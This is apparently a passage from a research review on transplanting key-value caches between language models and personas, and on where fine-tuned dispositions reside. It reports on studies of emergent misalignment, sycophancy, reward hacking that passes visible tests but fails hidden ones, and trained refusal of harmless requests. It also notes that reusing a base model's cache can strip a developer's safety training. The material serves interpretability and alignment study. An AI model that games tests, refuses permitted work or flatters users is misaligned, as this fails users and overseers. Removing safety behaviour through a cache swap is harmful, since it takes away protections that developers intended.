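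The two edits to the rotated pairs support the same conclusion using keys alone. One did almost no damage, while the other did more than twice as much as the worst value edit. Keeping only the fast pairs cut the attention sink's share of attention from 46% to 0.05%. The sink is the opening marker or similar token that effectively switches a head off when the head attends to it. The lost share went to tokens that would normally have received almost no attention. A smaller shift of this kind may explain why the synthesized keys did damage, though Oskin did not test that.

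Average loss can also barely change when a model loses an important ability. The synthesized values raised loss by only 0.017 nats, and attention still went to the right passage, yet the model could not retrieve a single code. Most next words don't depend on a fact from thousands of tokens earlier, so losing access to such facts has little effect on the average. The same may be true of dispositions. Whether a model refuses can depend on the first few words of its answer, and editing keys or values could change those words while leaving the average loss almost unchanged.

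Retrieval in these tests worked only when the keys distinguished the digits and the values identified them.

### Keys matter at one step and values at another

Replacing all the distant keys or values at once can't show where in the model each one matters. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced them only in selected heads at selected tokens. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. They asked it questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model turns the image into 576 tokens, 144 per panel, and each token has its own keys and values.

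Every test paired a donor run with a recipient run. Their images contained the same shapes in different orders, with different letters, and their prompts asked about different shapes. Gandikota and colleagues chose the pairs so that each kind of information a patch might move would produce a different answer. For instance, if a patch moved only the donor's layout, the recipient run would use the panel where the shape named in its prompt appeared in the donor's image, and output the letter from that panel of its own image.

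A key patch recomputed one head's scores for the image tokens from the recipient's query and the donor's keys. The head's values and its scores for text tokens stayed the same. The three other query heads that normally share keys with this head still used the recipient's keys.

A value patch keeps the attention weights unchanged and replaces the values at chosen tokens with the donor's. This isolates the content term, one of the three terms into which a full swap is split.

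They ranked the model's 1,152 heads by patching each one alone. The results come from patching groups of 8 to 32 top-ranked heads together on 500 pairs not used for the ranking. Three groups matter here. "Binding heads" act at the word that names the shape and match it against the image to determine which panel to read. "Relay heads" carry that choice to the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. "Gaze heads" then read the letter from the chosen panel.

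| Heads | Donor's queries | Donor's keys | Donor's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | looks for the donor's shape (81.0%) | follows the donor's layout (83.1%) | answer unchanged (95.4%) |
| Relay | answer unchanged (86.9%) | answer unchanged (99.2%) | reads the donor's panel (87.5%) |
| Gaze | reads the donor's panel (74.0%) | – | gives the donor's letter (93.7%) |

The query and key patches in the first row used two sets of eight heads, most of which are binding heads. Patching the same number of random heads almost never produced the predicted answer.

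Keys therefore decide the outcome at one step of a single short answer, and values decide it at another. A researcher who tested only the binding heads would conclude that routing carries the answer, while one who tested only the relay heads would conclude that values do. Both would be right about the heads they tested, so a claim that "values carry refusal" also needs to specify which heads and tokens it covers.

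The binding heads' values contain a panel location that the model uses, even though the answers in the first row did not change. Panel 3 is in the same place in both images, so swapping those values replaces one copy of the location with another. An experiment on personas could fail in the same way if the donor and recipient happened to share the relevant part of their values.

Gandikota and colleagues also traced how values in one layer change where a later layer attends. They patched the donor's binding-head outputs into the recipient, which normally makes the recipient read the donor's panel. When they prevented the patch from changing the gaze heads' queries, the recipient kept its own answer in 98.4% of cases. The relay heads' values carry the choice of panel to the colon, where it affects the answer by changing where the gaze heads attend. Elhage and colleagues described this kind of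 composition across layers, and here it occurs in a model of practical size.

Here too, sufficiency did not imply necessity. Blocking the gaze heads from the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between the shape's name and the colon had already encoded the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when the researchers blocked those tokens too. The relay heads had no such backup, and blocking their attention to the text left 7.8% of answers correct.

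In the study's closest task to a habit, several panels match and the model lists their letters from left to right without repeating any. After each letter, the binding heads match it to its panel, and the model continues from there. Gandikota and colleagues had these heads read keys from an image in which the last written letter sat one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, although its text so far was the same. The altered keys changed its record of how far it had got, so routing controlled an ongoing plan, though in an artificial task with one correct answer at each step.

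The timing of a replacement can matter as much as its content. Oskin hid a passage from the model and revealed it at different points in the question, without changing the passage's keys and values. With three similar passages competing, Mistral-7B read the code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage appeared one token before the word identifying the passage, and in none when it appeared one token after. In a similar test, processing the question again with the passage in place let the model read most of the codes it had missed. A cache transplant made after the model has processed the question could therefore fail even if it contains all the necessary information.

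### How much context late values need

A token's value can reflect both the token's identity and what the surrounding text has added to it. In Mistral-7B, token identity accounts for most of what distant values contribute to prediction. When Oskin reduced distant values to "the token's own earlier value", the model kept 84% of that contribution. With only the remainder, which comes from context, it kept 18%.

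He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, went further and trained models whose late values contain no context at all. In the last third of the layers, their method, Bank of Values, looks up each value in a learned table with one entry per vocabulary token. Every such layer has its own table and a learned scaling factor $\gamma$. If $t_j$ is the identity of token $j$ and $E[t_j]$ its entry in the table, a head's weighted average becomes

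$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\gamma\,E[t_j].$$

The model still computes queries and keys from the residual stream, so the attention weights $A_{ij}$ depend on context as usual.

The experiments used models with 135 million and 780 million parameters. At the larger size, with equal computing budgets, the tables lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 bits per byte of text and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. In a longer comparison, with both models trained on 100 billion tokens, the one with the tables did better on 16 of the 21 benchmarks.

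The table itself may account for part of the gain. A version that computed context-free values from each token's embedding, without a table, scored 0.259, about the same as the standard model. He and colleagues suspect that the table did better partly because it needs less computation per token, which let the model train on more text within the same budget. The table-free version's score is still informative about keys and values, because it shows that removing context from the late values did not measurably lower the average score.

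Adding the ordinary values back to the context-free ones did not help much either. In the 135-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.845 with or without them. When they were included, training pushed their weight close to zero in several layers.

The result holds only for late layers. When He and colleagues reused the first layer's values throughout the 780-million-parameter model, the loss rose to 0.741 and the average benchmark score fell to 0.210. The score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 0.396 to 0.230. Lower layers apparently need values that include information that earlier layers have computed about each token.

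In the last third of a Bank of Values model's layers, a token's value does not depend on context, so the word "never" has the same value in a safety instruction as in a recipe. Context can change a head's output in these layers only through the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. If two runs have the same tokens in their prompts, transplanting these layers' values for those tokens from one run to the other would have no effect.

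The lower two thirds of such a model still have ordinary values, which can carry a disposition into the residual stream, and the late feed-forward steps can act on it directly. The routing therefore need not carry a persona or a refusal. He and colleagues also didn't train chat models or measure any disposition.

Their models were also trained from the start to work without contextual values, whereas existing models were not. In Mistral-7B, the context part of the values matters more towards the end of the network, where Oskin found that it accounts for about a third of what distant values contribute. So a transformer can perform well without context in its late values, but the models people use today do get some context from them.

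### Predictable vectors need not be important ones

A different kind of comparison measures how similar one model's keys and values are to another's. The NVIDIA study *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear regressions to predict the keys and values of Qwen3-32B from those of Qwen3-14B for the same tokens. Its goal was to let one model continue from another's cache without processing the whole text again.

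For each layer of the larger model, the most predictive single layer of the smaller one explained, on average, 56% of the variance in the keys, after the rotation for position was removed, and 32% of the variance in the values. With eight layers of the smaller model, the figures rose to 79% and 65%, and with all its layers, they rose to 85% and 76%. Much of the gap between keys and values therefore reflects how the smaller model spreads the relevant information over its layers.

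The lower figure for values does not show that they hold whatever makes each model distinctive, including its dispositions. Explained variance counts every direction in a vector equally, whereas only the part of a key that lies along a query affects attention. A regression could predict 90% of the variance in the keys and still get every attention score wrong. Similarly, the unexplained part of a value might contain something that affects behaviour, or only variation that later layers ignore.

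Heo and colleagues gave models a predicted cache and measured how much of their normal accuracy they kept on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. Across 12 combinations of model pair and direction, the share of variance in the keys that the predictions explained had almost no relation to the accuracy kept (a correlation of −0.20). The similarity between the resulting attention outputs and the normal ones was more closely related to it (+0.57), although 12 cases are few. Keys and values were replaced together in every case, so their separate effects on accuracy can't be determined from these results.

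In one case, using linear regression to predict the cache of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model from that of an 8-billion-parameter one kept only 58.7% of normal accuracy. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised this to 95.5%. Yet on HellaSwag text, the network's predicted keys were still slightly worse, as measured by explained variance, than using the average key for every token. The errors had moved to directions that have little effect on attention scores.

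Oskin also found the reverse. With synthesized keys that had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the real ones (where 1 means the same direction), the model retrieved no codes. When it instead rebuilt the entries by processing the passage without its preceding context, the keys' similarity was only 0.84, but the model retrieved every code, even from a million tokens away. Entries that match closely on average can still lack the few details a task depends on. If fine-tuning creates a disposition by changing a small part of the keys or values, a comparison of overall variance could miss that change.

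## Moving the cache between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Copying the whole cache also copies any small part of the keys or values that holds a disposition. Loos and Eberle copied whole caches between models, using the three models and 12 behaviours introduced earlier, to find out whether a fine-tuned model behaves differently because it processes the prompt differently or because it writes the answer differently. This method can separate the two explanations because one model can process the prompt and another can answer from the resulting keys and values.

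### One model reads, the other answers

Each pair consists of a chat model and a fine-tuned copy of it. Loos and Eberle call the chat model the base model, although its developer has already trained it to follow instructions, so "the original" is a less ambiguous name. They made the copies with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small learned correction to them. The two models have the same tokenizer and cache layout, so keys and values can be moved between them without conversion, and moving them would change nothing if the correction were zero.

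Loos and Eberle copied caches in both directions and varied how much they copied. At the smallest level, the recipient received the donor's cache for every prompt token except the last, which it processed itself. At the middle level, both models processed the last prompt token. The recipient picked the first answer token, and then the donor's keys and values for the last prompt token replaced the recipient's in the cache. At the largest level, both models also processed every answer token. The recipient still chose each token, but the donor's entries replaced its own throughout the answer.

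Success at the largest level is weaker evidence about the prompt, because the fine-tuned model keeps running throughout the answer and the original model contributes only its processing of the current token.

The tasks measured behaviour outside the training examples. In the training conversations for sycophancy, the assistant agreed with geographical claims, half of them false, and the test counted how often the model endorsed false claims about other subjects. The test for emergent misalignment used open-ended questions outside the training domain. Another language model graded the answers, and those scoring at least 4 out of 5 for "evil" counted as misaligned. The four response conventions were always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asked for only a number.

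### Dispositions moved and most capabilities did not

The original model generally adopted the conventions when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The weakest case was lowercase writing on Qwen2.5, which levelled off at about 48% of answers. The dispositions also transferred substantially once the transplant included the last prompt token or the answer. For example, one Qwen2.5 model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. When the original model used that model's cache for every token, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 0% with its own cache and 7.2% for the fine-tuned model. The original model therefore reached two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate without being trained to give misaligned answers, although the fine-tuned model also processes the answer in this condition.

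Most of the fine-tuned model's capabilities did not transfer with its cache. Using the fine-tuned model's cache did not enable the base model to extract records or parse sentences, and only partly enabled it to convert Georgian and Hungarian spelling to phonemes.

In the opposite direction, most conventions and dispositions disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache. Removing sycophancy generally required replacing more of the cache. The fine-tuned model kept the capabilities much better, although it got worse at record extraction and parsing when the base model's entries also replaced its own for the answer.

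A transplant could remove a behaviour by making the model incoherent, so Loos and Eberle checked for that. On the conventions and sycophancy, a judge model gave mean coherence scores of 97 to 99 out of 100. Coherence failed most clearly in parsing, where replacing the fine-tuned model's entire cache caused repetitive loops in 17% to 41% of answers. The loss of parsing ability in that condition is therefore poor evidence about where the ability is normally located.

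They sorted the behaviours into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Cache is insufficient | misalignment on Qwen when the transplant leaves out the last prompt token | record extraction, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian phonemes |

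Most behaviours fall in the top-left or bottom-right cell. The other two cells correspond to the logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use. Step-by-step reasoning on Llama resembles an OR gate, since either the cache or the fine-tuned weights can produce it. The original Llama already reasoned this way fairly often, which may be why the transplant made little difference.

When the last prompt token is left out of the cache swap, Qwen is misaligned only if the fine-tuned weights process that token while reading the fine-tuned cache. The original model doesn't become misaligned when given the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned model doesn't stay misaligned when given the original cache.

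### Old skills and new information

Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA training may work like learned steering, changing how the model represents the prompt and so activating something the original model could already do. All of the conventions fit this explanation, because prompting for them works about as well as fine-tuning. The record-extraction task is very different, because its key names, unit conversions and codes follow a house style that appears only in the training data. The parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 labels that no test prompt lists.

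This is similar to Petrov and colleagues' finding that a learned prefix can select an existing skill but is poor at adding a new one. Loos and Eberle deliberately chose capabilities that the original model is weak in, so their tasks can't show whether an ability the model already had, but seldom used, would move with the cache. The contrast between dispositions and capabilities may therefore be better understood as one between activating something the model already has and supplying something new.

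A cache can also carry a capability. Loos and Eberle point to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), in which Gupta, Isola and colleagues trained cached keys and values directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In *ICaRus* (2026), Woo, Kil and colleagues instead divided a transformer into a part that writes the cache and a part that predicts tokens from it. They froze the first part and fine-tuned only the second, which lets several models share an identical cache. Any difference between those models must come from how they read the cache. So where a behaviour ends up depends partly on which weights training can change.

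Evidence from a much larger model also suggests that a cache can transmit a way of answering. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) took the cache of the post-trained version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, and gave it to the pretrained version, which has had no instruction training. The prompt contained a long list of labelled items and an instruction to return only the item with a given label. With its own cache, the pretrained model usually restated the question and scored 0%. With the post-trained model's cache, it scored 91.15% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens and 35.42% at 32,000.

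The borrowed cache covered both the list and the instruction, so the improvement could come from better access to the items, a better grasp of what kind of answer to give, or both. Tao and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work. But the pretrained model usually failed by restating the question, which is more a failure to answer in the right format than a failure to remember the items.

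A model's conventions do not always transfer with its cache. In another of Tao and colleagues' model pairs, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero on the same task because it began by thinking aloud and ran out of its eight-token allowance. When they gave its cache to a later version trained to answer directly, that version returned the right item in 80.21% of cases at 512 tokens. The cache was good enough for retrieval, but it evidently did not make the later version think aloud first.

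They also found small differences in manner between successive DeepSeek versions. When asked which of two bands was still together, the newer version answered "Switchfoot", but with the older version's cache it answered "Switchfoot is still together". On one question-answering test, 46.2% of answers began with the same token and then diverged. The average score barely changed (45.9 against 46.2), so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of these differences.

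### A handful of fixed tokens

The difference between the smallest and middle levels is one token, and for the dispositions it mattered a great deal. To see which other positions mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the transplant one token at a time. They took answers that the donor had written, had the recipient process them over the donor's cache for the first $k$ positions, and recorded the probabilities it gave to each next token. They then computed

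$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{orig}}(k)}{D_{\text{ft}}(k) + D_{\text{orig}}(k)},$$

where $D_{\text{orig}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the original model's predictions, and $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the same for the fine-tuned model. A score of 0 means that the recipient predicts exactly like the original, and 1 means that it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned model. The score is only a ratio. Divergences of 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.5, and so do divergences of 5 and 5, where the recipient resembles neither model.

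When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5's cache was transplanted into the original model, much of the shift towards the fine-tuned model happened within the system prompt. This was true of German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning, and misalignment from financial or sports advice. The score jumped at some tokens of the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation), and at the name "Qwen" and the comma after it in the sentence that states the model's identity. Adding the user's question to the transplant mostly had no notable effect. Adding the template tokens between the question and the answer then produced another shift, moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions.

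Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost all of the shift came from the template tokens just before the answer. When the transplant stopped at the end of the user's question, the scores for conventions and dispositions were still only 0.02 to 0.17.

The template tokens are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can therefore "write" a behaviour into them, where it is available to every later token. The user's question varies between examples, so it offers no such fixed place. Loos and Eberle cite two related findings about safety training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracted a direction for refusal at the template tokens after the user's instruction. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions tend to depend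 on the template region. But Loos and Eberle warn that effects found at the same positions do not necessarily share a mechanism.

Which template tokens matter may depend on how widely a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models under 15 system prompts and tested each one under other prompts too. Some behaviours were confined to the training prompt, while others appeared under almost every prompt. For two of the four behaviours, the researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual vectors at a single layer with the original model's, either at the system prompt and the header of the user's turn or at the header that opens the assistant's turn.

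One group of models had learned to mention goblins. In the models that did so mainly under prompts similar to their training prompt, replacing the vectors at the system prompt and user header reduced the habit substantially, while replacing those at the assistant header did little. In the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many prompts, the effects were reversed. For reward hacking, measured as writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, the assistant header mattered more in most models. Across both behaviours, those that generalised more narrowly depended more on the system prompt and user header. Zhao and colleagues propose that the assistant header carries the influence of a default persona shared across contexts.

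This fits the transplant results quite well. Emergent misalignment is broad by definition, and the last prompt token, which had a large effect on the dispositions, is part of the assistant header on Qwen2.5 and Llama. However, the evidence is a correlation over two behaviours, and replacing a residual vector changes the queries, keys and values computed from it together.

### Restoring alignment before the question arrives

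The same four researchers, with Aryaman Arora and Yiyou Sun, studied emergent misalignment directly in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026). According to Loos and Eberle, the team restored alignment in misaligned fine-tuned models by replacing their cache with the original model's at every position before the user's query. The replaced entries therefore contained nothing about the query. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again.

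They also tried to prevent the problem during training by adding a penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to those of the original model. The unwanted generalisation decreased. This makes it less likely that the transplant worked only by disrupting the model, because the model learned under this constraint and still generalised less. The penalty covers both keys and values, so this result doesn't show which of them has to stay in place.

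It is less clear how this fits with the importance of the assistant header, which comes after the user's query and was not replaced in the transplant. One explanation is that the model computes the header's keys and values while attending to everything before it, so restoring the earlier entries changes the header's entries too. This effect is smaller when there is little before the query to restore. On Qwen3.5, which has no default system prompt, Loos and Eberle replaced the fine-tuned cache up to the end of the user's question, and the model's predictions still scored 0.98 to 1.00 on the scale where 1 is the fine-tuned model. A repair that stopped before the query would probably have achieved very little on that model.

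The effect of a repair depends on its depth as well as its position. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applied a training penalty at layer 20 to prevent emergent misalignment, but after two epochs of training on financial data, about 32% of answers were misaligned again. The researchers then replaced the model's internal states for the prompt with the original model's, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment, and Loos and Eberle note that replacements in earlier layers reduced it most. No answers became refusals or incoherent text, so the improvement did not come from the model breaking down.

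The algebra suggests why earlier layers would work better. Replacing the states at layer 5 changes the keys and values that every layer above it computes for the prompt. Replacing them at layer 25 leaves all the fine-tuned entries in the layers below unchanged, so the answer tokens can still attend to them.

Tao and colleagues measured how a borrowed cache affects later layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At layer 37, they computed the attention output using cached entries from either version of the model, and incoming residual vectors from either a normal run or one that had used the borrowed cache in earlier layers. Replacing only the layer's cached entries changed the output by 0.019, in squared error relative to the normal output. Replacing only the incoming vectors changed it by 0.473, and replacing both changed it by 0.530. By that depth, most of the borrowed cache's influence came through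 the residual stream, from which the layer computes its queries.

Swapping keys or values only in the late layers would therefore have missed most of the effect. The task here was retrieval, so it is still unclear whether a disposition spreads through the layers in the same way.

### Stronger training moves behaviour out of the cache

Loos and Eberle obtained all their main results using LoRA at a single, fairly low learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. For the German convention on Qwen2.5, they varied the learning rate and measured how often the fine-tuned model still answered in German when using the original model's cache, at the smallest level of transplant.

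| Learning rate | German answers after LoRA | German answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0% | 0% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0% | 60–62% |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | – | 97% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 64% | – |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86% | – |

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and behaves roughly like LoRA at an eight times higher learning rate. In both columns, the fine-tuned model went from depending completely on its cache to depending on it very little. Blanket refusal followed the same pattern, and at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ it persisted in 100% of responses when the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache. The rank of the LoRA correction (its number of dimensions) mattered only at higher learning rates.

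The fine-tuned cache kept its influence across the whole range of LoRA learning rates, making the original model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. The cache and the weights could each produce the behaviour. The cache lost most of its influence only under the most aggressive full fine-tuning, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. It then made the original model answer in German just 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned models themselves did so almost every time. By then the behaviour was mostly in the weights that generate the answer.

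The learning rate made little difference to how well the capabilities transferred. Even at a rate of $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned model's cache did not enable the original model to extract records or parse sentences.

Misalignment behaved differently from the conventions. Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. When the transplant covered only the prompt, the original models gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time with the fine-tuned models' caches, and the fine-tuned models did so at most 2% of the time with the original models' caches. After full fine-tuning, misalignment therefore seemed to require both the fine-tuned prompt cache and the fine-tuned weights, even when the transplant included the last prompt token. Sycophancy behaved more like the conventions. When the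 fully fine-tuned models used the original models' caches, 45% to 80% of their answers remained sycophantic, compared with 9% to 24% after LoRA.

The cache carried refusal and sycophancy in these models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and were lightly trained on a narrow set of examples. It would be wrong to say that it always does, because whether the same behaviour in the same model depends on the cache can vary with how heavily the model was trained.

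### What a joint transplant leaves open

Loos and Eberle always moved keys and values together, so their results locate dispositions in the cache but don't distinguish between keys and values. In Qwen3.5, most layers don't store separate keys and values for each token.

The jumps at template tokens also don't show whether keys or values carry the disposition. Suppose a template token gets 5% of a head's attention in the original model, and its value pushes towards refusal with a strength of 1, so its contribution is 0.05. Fine-tuning could raise this to 0.5 entirely through routing, by changing the token's key so that it attracts 50% of the attention, or entirely through content, by making its value ten times stronger. Transplanting both vectors can bring over either change, and the refusal rate would look the same.

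The most direct comparison of keys and values for safety behaviour is in *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Loos and Eberle report that when Lin, Liu and colleagues reused a pretrained base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version, most of the models they tested became more harmful, and that the reused values mattered more than the reused keys. This supports the common view that values carry behaviour, and it concerns developers' own safety training rather than a habit that researchers added with a small fine-tune. Loos and Eberle give no figures for the ranking, so their account doesn't show how large the difference was or whether the keys had a substantial effect of their own.

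This transplant tests only which entries the safer model needs, not whether its values would be enough to make the base model refuse.

The finding that values matter more than keys does not necessarily show that content matters more than routing. The comparison misses any part of the safety training that works through the queries, and the base model's values in deep layers already depend on where its lower layers attended.

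Loos and Eberle suggest that running a fine-tuned model on the original model's prompt cache could reduce misalignment acquired in fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues show that essentially the same procedure can remove safety behaviour that a developer wanted. An operator who reuses caches to save computation might cause either effect without noticing, particularly if they check only task accuracy.

Any cache transplant between two versions of a model also pairs queries from one set of weights with keys from another, which can disrupt attention by itself. Transplants between two personas of a single model avoid this mismatch because the same weights produce every query, key and value.

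## Moving the cache between two personas

A model can play very different characters with the same weights, depending on its system prompt. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this to move a persona through the cache of Llama-3.1-8B. One system prompt describes Nurse Reyes, an emergency-room veteran who gives terse, unsentimental answers. The other describes Priya, who left a coding bootcamp three months ago, apologises a lot and second-guesses herself mid-sentence. In every run, the user says their sourdough starter died and asks what they did wrong.

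### How the swap works

The researchers first ran the model as Priya and saved its keys and values at every step. They then ran it as the nurse and, after each new token, overwrote cached entries with Priya's entries from the same step. The saved entries cover Priya's system prompt, the question, and the answer the model wrote as Priya. Overwriting the whole cache therefore removes the nurse's prompt and replaces the model's record of its current answer with the record of Priya's answer.

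The experiment tested 13 interventions, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens each. One overwrote every layer, six overwrote a band of layers, four rearranged the nurse's own entries, and two blended the nurse's entries with Priya's. The nurse and Priya were chosen from 30 personas because the model's internal states for the two are unusually far apart (7.2 units, against a typical distance of about 3). That makes an effect easier to detect, but a swap between more similar personas might give different results.

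To measure the persona in the text, they counted how many times per 100 words 19 phrases typical of Priya appeared, such as "bootcamp", "um" and "oh no". They also computed lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is low when an answer is repetitive.

The third measure is how closely the cached vectors align with those of each persona. For each key or value, the researchers calculated its cosine similarity to the corresponding vector from an ordinary Priya run, then subtracted its cosine similarity to the one from an ordinary nurse run. A positive gap means the vector is closer to Priya's. They computed these gaps from only one of the ten answers in each condition. For some conditions, they also measured whether the residual vector at layer 28 was closer to the model's average state as Priya (a positive number) or as the nurse (a negative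 number).

| Layers replaced | Priya markers per 100 words | Lexical diversity | Value gap in replaced layers | Key gap in replaced layers | Residual stream at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −1.38 |
| 9 to 20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.38 | +3.83 |
| 21 to 31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.37 | +4.09 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.36 to 0.41 | +3.96 |

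### The middle layers moved the persona most cleanly

Replacing layers 9 to 20 made the nurse run sound like Priya without much repetition. Replacing the late layers also produced many of Priya's phrases, but the text was very repetitive. Replacing the early layers had almost no effect, and the model kept giving fluent answers about sourdough.

The early-layer result need not conflict with *BLOCK-EM*, where restoring the original model's states in earlier layers reduced misalignment most. Restoring those states also changed the prompt's keys and values in every layer above. Sun and colleagues overwrote only the cached entries of layers 1 to 8, so new tokens could still read the nurse's entries for the prompt in all the layers above.

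Full replacement scored highest on Priya's phrases, but this does not mean that it transferred the persona best. In a separate test with longer answers, an ordinary Priya run produced 17.5 markers per 100 words over the first 40 words. The middle-layer swap produced 16.7 and full replacement 28.3, far more than the persona it was supposed to reproduce. One reason is probably that the answers got stuck in loops such as "three months, three months, three months", and "three months" is on the list of Priya's phrases. (The main figure of 24.8 is also slightly uncertain, since a recount in the paper's appendix gives 22.6.)

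The model may have repeated itself because full replacement kept erasing its record of what it had just written. This can't be the whole explanation, since the late-layer swap left that record intact in the lower layers and caused even more repetition. Sun and colleagues consider the mechanism unresolved.

Many of Priya's phrases are hesitations and apologies, so a model whose writing is breaking down can look more like her. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown control of a persona's behaviour. They tried to design a second target persona that was fluent but still distinctive, and stopped because superficial features such as answer length were enough to identify it. The middle-layer result is the most convincing, because those answers used Priya's phrases at about her normal rate and stayed fairly varied. The effect also lasted for 150 tokens in three longer samples.

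Within the middle band, replacing only layers 9 to 12 produced 0.5 markers per 100 words, replacing only layers 13 to 16 produced 5.6, and replacing only layers 17 to 20 produced 6.2. When the researchers replaced each entry in layers 9 to 20 with an equal blend of the nurse's and Priya's, the rate was 3.2, only about a fifth of the rate for the full swap of those layers. The shortfall could be because attention weights don't change in proportion to the keys, or because of nonlinear steps in later layers.

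The four rearrangements shuffled the nurse's entries or shifted them by one, three or five positions. The answers contained almost none of Priya's phrases. Sun and colleagues describe this as a common failure to transfer the persona, but these caches contained nothing of Priya's to transfer. If each key moved together with its value, and the keys already included their rotation for position, the rearrangement wouldn't change the attention output for new tokens, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The answers' high lexical diversity (0.84 to 0.88) is compatible with that.

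### Similar alignment, different behaviour

Sun and colleagues' main conclusion is that the alignment of internal representations does not reliably predict behaviour. The clearest examples are the early and middle bands, which had value gaps of 0.91 and 0.89 but marker rates of 0.3 and 15.5. The values in both bands had to match Priya's closely because the researchers copied them from her run. The comparison therefore shows that having Priya's keys and values in some layers isn't enough, and that the choice of layers matters.

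The residual stream is a fairer test because the researchers did not set it directly in the middle-layer swap. It predicted the persona reasonably well. In all six conditions where they measured it, the residual vector was closer to Priya's average when the text was more like hers, and closer to the nurse's when it was not. It did not predict whether the text was coherent. Full, middle and late replacement all scored within 0.3 units of one another, although the lexical diversity of the text ranged from 0.39 to 0.77.

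### The same words under two prompts

Priya's saved cache contains the words of her earlier answer as well as the effects of her system prompt. The model might therefore sound like her because it is attending to that answer and continuing its style, as it would with any passage in its context.

To rule this out as the only explanation, Sun and colleagues ran the model twice in parallel on identical answer tokens, once under the nurse's system prompt and once under Priya's. At each step they overwrote the nurse run's cached keys and values with the Priya run's for the same token. Because the answer's wording was the same in both runs, any difference between the two sets of entries comes from the system prompt.

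Replacing the cache in the middle layers still moved the residual stream at layer 28 towards Priya (+3.60, compared with +3.83 before), as did replacing it in the late layers (+2.42) or all layers (+2.83). Replacing it in the early layers left the residual stream on the nurse's side (−1.09). A system prompt can therefore change the keys and values of later, identical words enough to shift the model's internal state towards a persona.

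The effect on the text was less clear. The middle-layer swap produced 10.7 of Priya's phrases per 100 words, but lexical diversity fell to 0.60. Full replacement produced only 3.3, compared with about 22 in the main experiment under the same stricter counting rule. Much of its apparent success there probably depended on having Priya's own earlier answer in the cache. The set-up itself also seems to damage the text, because replacing more of the nurse's entries with Priya's should otherwise have made the answers more like ordinary Priya answers. Sun and colleagues say that forcing both runs to share tokens reduces fluency, and they rely on the internal measure for this test.

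### Why the value gap is larger than the key gap

The swap replaced keys and values together. In layers 9 to 20, it produced an alignment gap of 0.89 for values and 0.38 for keys. The gaps would have been the same whichever of the two caused the change in the text, so the larger gap for values is not evidence that values carry much more of the persona than keys do.

The definition of the gap explains why. In the replaced layers, the run's vectors are Priya's vectors, so their similarity to Priya's is exactly 1:

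$$\text{gap} = \cos(\text{run},\text{Priya}) - \cos(\text{run},\text{nurse}) = 1 - \cos(\text{Priya},\text{nurse}).$$

A gap of 0.89 means that the values of the two ordinary runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 before any intervention. For keys the similarity was about 0.62. The gap measures how different the two runs already were, not the effect of swapping them. Full replacement (0.94) and middle-layer replacement (0.89) both copied Priya's values exactly in these layers, so the difference between their gaps must come from differences between the runs used for comparison.

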